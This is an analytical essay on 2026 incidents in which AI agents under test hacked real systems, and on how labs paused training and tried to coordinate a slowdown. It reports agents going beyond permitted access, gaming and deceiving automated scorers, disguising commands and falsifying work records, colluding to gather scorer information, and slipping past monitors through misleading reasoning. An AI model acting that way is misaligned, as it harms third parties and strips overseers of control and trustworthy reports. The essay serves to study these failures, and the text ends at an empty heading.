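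The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning acknowledged such signs only about 1% of the time.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model stated or considered this from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. Only a plain statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

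It is less clear whether the model believed its claim that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask about possible harm, the model acknowledged the harm 13% of the time, or 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The difference is modest, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was knowingly lying in its reasoning.

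Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped by itself. That now looks like luck, since the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. But when Anthropic gave it a way to abandon a broken exercise without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that the model persists with its task when it has no obvious way out, rather than looking for companies to attack.

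Most of these cases involved impossible or broken tasks. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, which make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes a milder precedent from 2024, in which a target computer failed to start and OpenAI's o1 broke into the software running the test and took the flag from there.

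Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so broken tasks do not fully explain the misbehaviour. Models also behave very differently under the same conditions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that at least part of the situation was fake. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the set-up cannot explain the gap between models.

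OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some ended their runs, giving up their chance of passing, to gather information about the scorer for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another, though only in small trials.

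In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They wanted to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI wanted to measure their ability, but they aimed to beat the test, so they were misaligned in the narrow sense that they didn't do what their developer intended. Nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted power or survival for its own sake. But the investigators looked almost entirely at one week of activity and had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, so they could have missed subtler motives.

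The best explanation across the cases is that models pursued their tasks recklessly and human error let them reach real systems. Such recklessness is already a form of misalignment, even in a model with no long-term plan of its own.

### Too mild or too alarming?

Anthropic now calls its incidents serious, but not a new kind of misalignment. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and thinks current training methods can probably correct it.

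Some outsiders have found the companies' language too soft. Anthropic described the break-ins as a failure of operational security, which TechSpot called "corpo-speak". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presented the British case as evidence of "a growing problem of control".

Others suspected exaggeration. The security company Truesec warned early that the Hugging Face story might be marketing or a distraction from poor security. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not have hacked anyone without prompting. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a commentary for the security firm Sophos, treated both companies' cases mainly as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented.

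Truesec's suspicion looks less plausible now that outside investigators have read the agents' messages and reasoning. McKerchar is largely right about prevention, and Anthropic agrees that sealed test environments would have prevented its incidents. But the risk of losing control depends more on what a model does when containment fails, which the calmer readings don't fully address. In simulated programming and data work that had nothing to do with hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, which supports Anthropic's view that training can help.

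Anthropic's safeguards would have caught some of this behaviour. The filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents the company disclosed in July. A separate system that reviews each action an agent takes would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

The monitor that Anthropic uses to review records afterwards did worse with Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. A model that reasons its way to a false conclusion can therefore mislead its overseers, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps, which outside testers described in METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).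 OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations of its most capable models.

### Did haste contribute?

The economist Kenneth Rogoff blames the Hugging Face attack on the race between the United States and China. *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, the Pearls and Irritations article that presents his argument, offers no evidence for this connection beyond the attack itself.

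Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, provides better evidence. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, which means giving them large numbers of practice tasks and rewarding success. If a flaw in a task lets a model earn the reward by cheating, the model learns to cheat. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. Some flawed tasks still got through, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

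Anthropic tested what such flaws could do by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models ever did. OpenAI found that the model mainly responsible for the real attack had earned rewards for cheating and cheated more as training went on. So hurried training could plausibly produce reckless models. But Anthropic's experiment used only flawed tasks, whereas normal training mixes them with many sound ones. Anthropic also does not think that flawed tasks were the only cause.

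Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 points to another kind of commercial pressure. The company chose the version trained without some early exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. Employees had found that version much more usable, and the company expected customers to agree. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of them scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, while Mythos 5 scored 4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Competition for customers may have influenced the choice, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it was hurrying to release the model before a rival.

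OpenAI restarted the tests only two days after taking a compromised service offline, which looks hasty. The company says the leaders handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Poor communication could have led to the same decision even if OpenAI had had no competitors. Anthropic gave up some speed before the incidents became known. In February it discarded three days of training after noticing signs of cheating, and in the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

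The British case is the best reason to doubt that rivalry explains every incident. AISI has no product to sell, yet it gave powerful agents open internet access without monitoring designed to watch them as they worked. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Competition between labs may still have contributed indirectly by making models improve faster than their testers adapted. There is good evidence that speed weakened safety work at Anthropic, but less evidence that it did so elsewhere, and none of the companies' accounts shows that they moved fast because they feared a rival.

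## What one lab can control by itself

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training without a government order or an agreement with rivals. A company that races for the sake of safety depends on decisions like these, because it can make them without anyone else's consent.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

The argument for joining the race to make it safer has four premises:

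1. Others will build advanced AI anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast".
2. AI will be safer if a careful lab is among its leading builders. Anthropic's safety policy warns that a pause by one lab alone could lead to "a world that is less safe", a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
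3. A lab has to move at close to full speed to stay at the front. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have an effect on how AGI changes society.
4. The influence a lab gains does more good than the speed it adds does harm. Anthropic's claim to have helped start a "race to the top" is a claim of this kind.

Amodei expects others to build advanced AI because the method is simple and the rewards are enormous. Models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He thinks authoritarian countries would keep developing AI even if every company in the democracies stopped.

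The argument that someone else would build advanced AI anyway is about whether it gets built, but much of the danger depends on when. Every lab can make the same argument, so several labs can each call themselves replaceable while together they set the pace. A lab deciding alone can reply that it controls only its own contribution, which rivals would soon replace.

Amodei's wider claim, that even slowing AI substantially is "fundamentally untenable", is harder to defend. He himself proposes denying authoritarian countries chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, so that democracies can use the lead to build more carefully. In June, Anthropic also called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The premise does hold for one lab acting alone, and the argument depends only on that case.

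The second premise holds only if the lab is more careful than its rivals. Every lab can believe that it is, and in Tan's model this belief is one more reason to deploy first. Anthropic has the best overall grade in the *AI Safety Index*, yet its Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in the British test. A lab can still be useful without building the safest model, as long as others copy the precautions it develops.

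### The race to the top

A race to the top, in which labs compete on safety, works only if outsiders can compare what the labs do. Amodei hopes labs will compete this way over documents like Claude's constitution, which describes in ordinary language the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. Anyone can criticise the document or compare it with another company's, so labs would have a reason to publish good ones.

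Safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to its rivals in roughly this way. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing, after the summer's incidents, to appear more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. The concern about losing customers limits which practices are likely to spread. Publishing a constitution takes few resources, but OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power to serve customers or do more research.

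Labs can also follow one another in backing away from safety commitments, as the weakening of pledges to pause suggests. A race to the top is therefore most plausible for visible measures that are easy to adopt, and least plausible for slowing down.

### How fast a careful lab has to go

A lab that fell far behind could not study the most capable models directly, and governments and customers would have less reason to listen to it. It would also have less revenue to spend on computing power. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Nick Moës, who wants any pause to cover the whole industry, warns that a lab slowing down alone risks losing its place to Anthropic.

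These are reasons to stay near the front, but they do not show that a lab must go at full speed. OpenAI delayed Astra for about four weeks in August, and a later version still came first on the SemiAnalysis test in November. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general use for nine weeks, and its annualized revenue is now higher than OpenAI's. A lab therefore seems able to delay a release by a month or two without losing its place near the front. Neither case shows what would happen to a leading lab that stopped for six months.

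### Does joining do more good than harm?

A new lab speeds up the others because it adds competition and may publish methods they can use. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, the regular improvement with scale that he now cites as a reason nobody can stop AI. Others would probably have noticed the pattern, but perhaps later.

In Gan's main scenario, a third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Even if the newcomer then gave up the race almost entirely, the chance would be 57%, so staying out would have been slightly safer. If it instead persuaded both rivals to join it in doing five times as much safety research, the chance would fall to 53.6%, which would only undo the harm of its own entry. The objection to entering is weaker when more labs are already racing, since a fourth lab adds six percentage points instead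 of 22.

Defenders of joining can reply that the labs in Gan's model have no way to make one another more careful, which is the main thing a safety-minded lab hopes to do. But their argument then requires that rivals could replace the lab's contribution to speed but not its contribution to safety. If rivals could not replace its contribution to speed, its entry would accelerate AI considerably. This combination is unusual, but it could occur if other companies would have built equally capable models and taken fewer precautions with them. The labs assert this more often than they demonstrate it.

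Anthropic has a stronger case for staying in the race than it had for joining. If it closed now, rivals could hire its researchers and rent its chips. They would also keep the investments they made while competing with it, so closing would undo only part of the acceleration Anthropic caused by joining.

### What a lab decides about its models

A lab decides what data a model learns from, which tasks it practises and what behaviour is rewarded. It has less control over the result. Amodei calls the process "more an art than a science". In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real thinking.

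A lab also cannot easily build a model that is very good at programming without making it good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A lab that wants those gains therefore has to manage the danger mostly by deciding who can use the model and for what.

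A lab can give users very different levels of access to the same model. OpenAI gives a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, offers ordinary customers a filtered version, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic blocks requests that look like distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. These controls work only while the model stays on computers that the lab or its partners run.

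Labs also choose what to publish for others to copy. In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of rules. Testers should check that the sandbox is sealed, check that each exercise has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false ("you do not have internet access"). Each rule addresses a mistake behind one of the summer's break-ins, and a rival could adopt them all without revealing how it trains its models.

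### Claude Mythos, from April to July

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it made this decision because of the large increase in capabilities. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the decision and noted that Anthropic aimed to give the software industry time to prepare.

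Anthropic gave its Mythos model first to organisations that could repair software. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. By June, several hundred organisations were using the model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

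Anthropic's head start did not last long. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison reported that the British institute had found GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on general sale, comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws.

"Comparable" needs some qualification. The UK AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks against small, undefended company networks. Mythos completed one of them in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, but ten attempts each are too few to show a reliable difference. Mythos also completed the other simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic was therefore still withholding some capability that the public could not get elsewhere, though less than in early April.

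On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. When a filter on Fable 5 detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

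Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filters on almost any request, and found none. The British institute made progress towards one in a short test, so the filters may only delay a skilled attacker.

According to the announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic wanted to launch the model "both safely and quickly", so it accepted filters that blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. It gave up some of the product's usefulness to avoid a longer wait. This is a more encouraging response to competitive pressure than cutting tests short, although customers who need those subjects may prefer a rival with narrower filters.

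If Anthropic had released the model in April, the public would have had such hacking ability at most 23 days before GPT-5.5 offered something similar, so the restriction did little to keep the ability out of circulation. It did more good by giving defenders a period of privileged access and Anthropic nine weeks to build filters. How much good it did depends on how many of the thousands of discovered flaws software makers repaired before attackers had comparable tools.

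Anthropic alone could not decide whether Fable 5 stayed on sale. On 12 June, the American government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Mythos 5 stayed restricted, though in August Anthropic built it into a code-scanning service for businesses, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Customers can have the model check their software but cannot freely direct it at other targets.

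### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI slowed down for two separate reasons, though news reports often treated them as a single "pause". The first was its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The second was Astra, a model that had no part in that attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

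| Work affected | What OpenAI did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Paused it immediately after the Hugging Face attack | Some code execution returned "fairly quickly"; OpenAI reviewed the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused it | Two weeks |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back | Until 28 August |
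| Astra work below the new security standard | Paused it on 7 August | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Release of Astra | Delayed it | Launched on 3 September |

OpenAI did not say when the hold on its largest run began. Even if it began on 20 July, when the company traced the attack to its own agents, it lasted less than six weeks. The hold interrupted OpenAI's most advanced work, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and product work continued throughout. Researchers moved most of the computing power freed from Astra to other models.

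OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the newsletter Sources that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". The company said the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical. OpenAI confirmed that rating and cleared the model for release in the same post, *Path to Astra* (2026).

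The safety results are mixed. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack by giving models the hardest hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running lines of alignment research, so the pause can explain only part of it. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations, Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so Astra had evidently not learned to resist every temptation similar to the one OpenAI tested.

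Anthropic was the only leading rival known to have paused training by the start of September. It stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and most of that work had resumed by 31 August. It also suspended outside testing of those models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had just discovered break-ins by its own models, and more than a thousand employees of the leading labs had signed a letter asking for help with slowing down. Either of these could have led Anthropic to pause even if OpenAI had not.

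There is better evidence that OpenAI influenced Anthropic by disclosing the attack. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted the search that uncovered its own break-ins, and led it to see that it also needed to strengthen the sandboxes themselves. The information was useful to Anthropic whether or not either company slowed down. A pause gives a rival no such benefit and may let it get ahead.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed both companies' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's delay of Astra was the more predictable of its two steps, because the company's framework required safeguards before development could continue. The two-week training pause followed no published rule, so outsiders could not have foreseen it, and they had no way to check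 when it began or what it covered. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's November decision to pause the general release of new advanced models.

### Investors and computing contracts

Both companies were reportedly preparing in September to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in a 2024 tax filing. According to Coinlive, Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, reads the change as a signal to investors and policymakers that safety concerns will not make the company back down in economic competition. A change of wording is slight evidence, though, and OpenAI slowed its most advanced training two years later.

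Amodei offers some evidence in the other direction. Anthropic supported AI regulation and export controls against the government's wishes. Many people warned him that the company would suffer for this, but its valuation rose more than sixfold within a year. Investors evidently tolerated a company that argued for rules, though this does not show how they would treat one that stopped improving its products.

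Computing contracts may put more pressure on a lab than shareholders do, because the lab owes the money whether or not its next model is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to spend at least $750 billion on computing power. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $75 billion a year, which is nearly all of Anthropic's current annualized revenue and more than OpenAI's. Both companies therefore need revenue to keep growing quickly, which they have achieved mainly by releasing new models.

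A short pause in training does not threaten a lab's plans for spending on computing power, since the lab can use the idle chips to serve customers or work on other models. But a slowdown of several years could make the contracts unaffordable. A lab that expects to need a long slowdown would have to negotiate the right to delay or cancel orders before signing. Announced sums are sometimes less binding than they sound. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI's data centre deal with Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than first reported.

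### Staff, boards and trusts

Employees can push a lab towards caution or speed. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the summer's letter on slowing down, and both companies endorsed it within hours. In April, Anthropic's leaders had enough support inside the company to move researchers from training to security and stop work on most new product features. But employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 trained without some of the exercises in accepting failure.

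In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped defeat the board that was supposed to restrain the company. It was a nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI's business and had no duty to make money for investors. In November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days with the support of most of the staff and the main investors. Martin Cid Magazine notes that nobody has clearly settled whether the board was right, or simply powerless against the loyalty Altman had built among employees and investors. Either way, the episode showed that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff can leave with him and the investors will pay them to continue elsewhere.

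OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept roughly a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. This gives the nonprofit strong formal control, but the committee would be using its power against a company that has far larger contracts and many more shareholders than it did when it took Altman back in 2023.

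Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would in time choose a majority of its directors. The trustees can replace directors who put profit too far ahead of safety, but they do not run the company or make decisions about individual models. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

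When OpenAI and Anthropic explained their pauses in August, neither mentioned a decision by its board, nonprofit or trust. Executives and safety teams appear to have made these choices, after incidents had embarrassed both companies and when both could tolerate a few weeks' delay. No outside director or trustee has yet had to stop a profitable model that the executives wanted to release.

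## The attempt to slow down together in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic could each pause for a few weeks on their own, but a longer slowdown would need their rivals to join. In September 2026 the heads of four leading American labs called for a longer slowdown. Their subsequent actions, and the government's, are the best test so far of whether labs can slow the race once they want to.

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

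On 4 June, Anthropic's research arm published *When AI Builds Itself*, according to The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer* (2026). The paper, by Marina Favaro and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argued that AI was already speeding up its own development and might soon design its successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark told CNN the situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

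Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have the option of a pause but set demanding conditions for using it. Fortune (2026) reported that several well-funded labs near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop on the same terms. The labs would also need a way to verify one another's compliance, and rules on what starts and ends a pause and who oversees it. A single lab could pause immediately, but Anthropic objected that this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else (quoted in Dawn, *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control*).

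These conditions nearly define a common rule, but they left every lab free to carry on, because a lab that accepted all of them had no reason to slow down until the others did. Goldstein described the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control. Anthropic promised only to study what a slowdown would require and to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to discuss it.

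### The calls of September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. In a post on X, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and the post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*.

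*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. According to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin), Coxon had warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Hubinger echoed the claim. A warning that something could happen is not an estimate of how likely it is. Still, senior safety researchers seldom agree in public with a colleague who has just quit over the danger.

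Other people inside the labs were worried too, as the employees' letter in the summer had shown. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive cited *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a sign that AI systems across the industry had begun to build their successors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Two developments had changed his mind. Progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire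 internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed "pacing", under which labs keep improving their models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps:

1. Every lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
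2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. That step makes a slowdown easier to check but does not slow anything down.

Amodei estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which makes the benefit of extra time less certain. Amodei answers that researchers can learn a great deal before they have a complete plan, because experiments on today's models show what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

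Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the industry its chips, did not. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Martin thought the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. The four who agreed had accepted a general direction, but nobody had yet proposed terms specific enough that a company could violate them.

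### The White House Accord

President Trump did not share their aim. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. According to Parekh, officials in Washington dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a hoax. The government also had an economic reason to resist. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown at a few companies might affect the whole economy.

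On 29 September, Trump gathered the companies' leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from the term that he ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" the same day. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

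1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

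The accord creates no new legal requirements and includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board, so nobody outside the company gains the power to stop a model. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

The accord could still improve safety at the weakest companies. xAI received an F in July's *AI Safety Index*, yet it has now accepted the same four layers as Anthropic. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for laws or regulations later. But the accord lets each company decide how strict its controls are, so a careless company can comply with weak ones.

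Those present disagreed about whether more should follow. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump announced the accord alongside his support for more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). OpenAI spent the day presenting new products, including a personal assistant, that let AI act more independently.

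The government resisted a slowdown but was open to cooperating with China. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei (2026) applauded these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline would let one country warn the other after something has gone wrong, such as an agent escaping its test environment. It wouldn't limit what either country builds, but it would give officials a way to talk to each other about AI safety, which any later agreement on pace would need.

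### What a common rule would need

A common rule has to specify what it limits, and the pace of progress is hard to measure. Officials could count computing power fairly easily. But METR found that growth in computing power did not explain why Anthropic was improving its models faster, so a limit on computing power alone would miss gains from better methods. OpenAI has introduced a way to measure capability based on perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI for it. This approach may miss abilities that a model gains later in training, when developers reward it for completing tasks instead of predicting text.

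In November Amodei suggested two limits that a law could impose. One would bar a lab from training or deploying a model beyond set capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. This would slow a lab when capabilities outpace safety, which is what makes speed dangerous. But somebody would have to judge whether the safety work is good enough, and researchers disagree about how to measure that.

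The other limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Inspectors could check this more easily, since they would mostly need to know when training ended and who has used the model since. The wait would slow research by less than its length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, the work they do in 90 days with the old one would take 75 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait sets them back 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, the wait sets them back 45 days. The waiting period therefore has the most effect when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is the situation Amodei wants to keep under control.

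Verifying a slowdown is harder than inspecting missiles. EM360Tech points out that a lab can train a frontier model with the same chips and data centres it uses for everything else, whereas nobody can hide a missile silo inside an ordinary business. Evaluators who work inside a lab, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, can see much more.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have the authority of the state behind them. An evaluator invited by a lab can report a broken promise but cannot make the lab keep it, and the lab may control what the public learns. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's autumn assessment, so a rival that needs proof of the company's restraint would have to trust METR's summary. That may be enough between American labs, but a foreign government would probably want its own inspectors.

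Other countries matter because the American lead is short. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, which is longer than that lead. If American labs slowed down by a year while Chinese labs kept their pace, the Chinese labs would catch up with or overtake them within that year. An American rule could therefore gain some months by itself, but gaining the full year or two would require China to slow down too or fall further behind.

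Amodei wants to talk to China about safety while denying it advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills in Congress to tighten chip controls. The two efforts could conflict, since Chinese leaders may see little reason to let inspectors into their data centres while the United States is trying to keep those data centres small. But the controls could also make China more willing to accept a limit, because a country that expects to fall behind has more to gain from one that also binds the leader.

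The labs would face a legal obstacle even if they trusted one another. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay their next models could look like that kind of deal. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society had said that price competition endangered public safety. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

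A law would solve this problem, because companies that each obey the same statute have not made an agreement. It would also provide the penalties that a promise lacks. Without a law, a lab can still announce what it will do if others act first, as Anthropic does for certain safeguards in its safety policy. But a lab that wants its rivals to slow down too depends on the government to require it, and the government wants them to go faster.

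### From October to December

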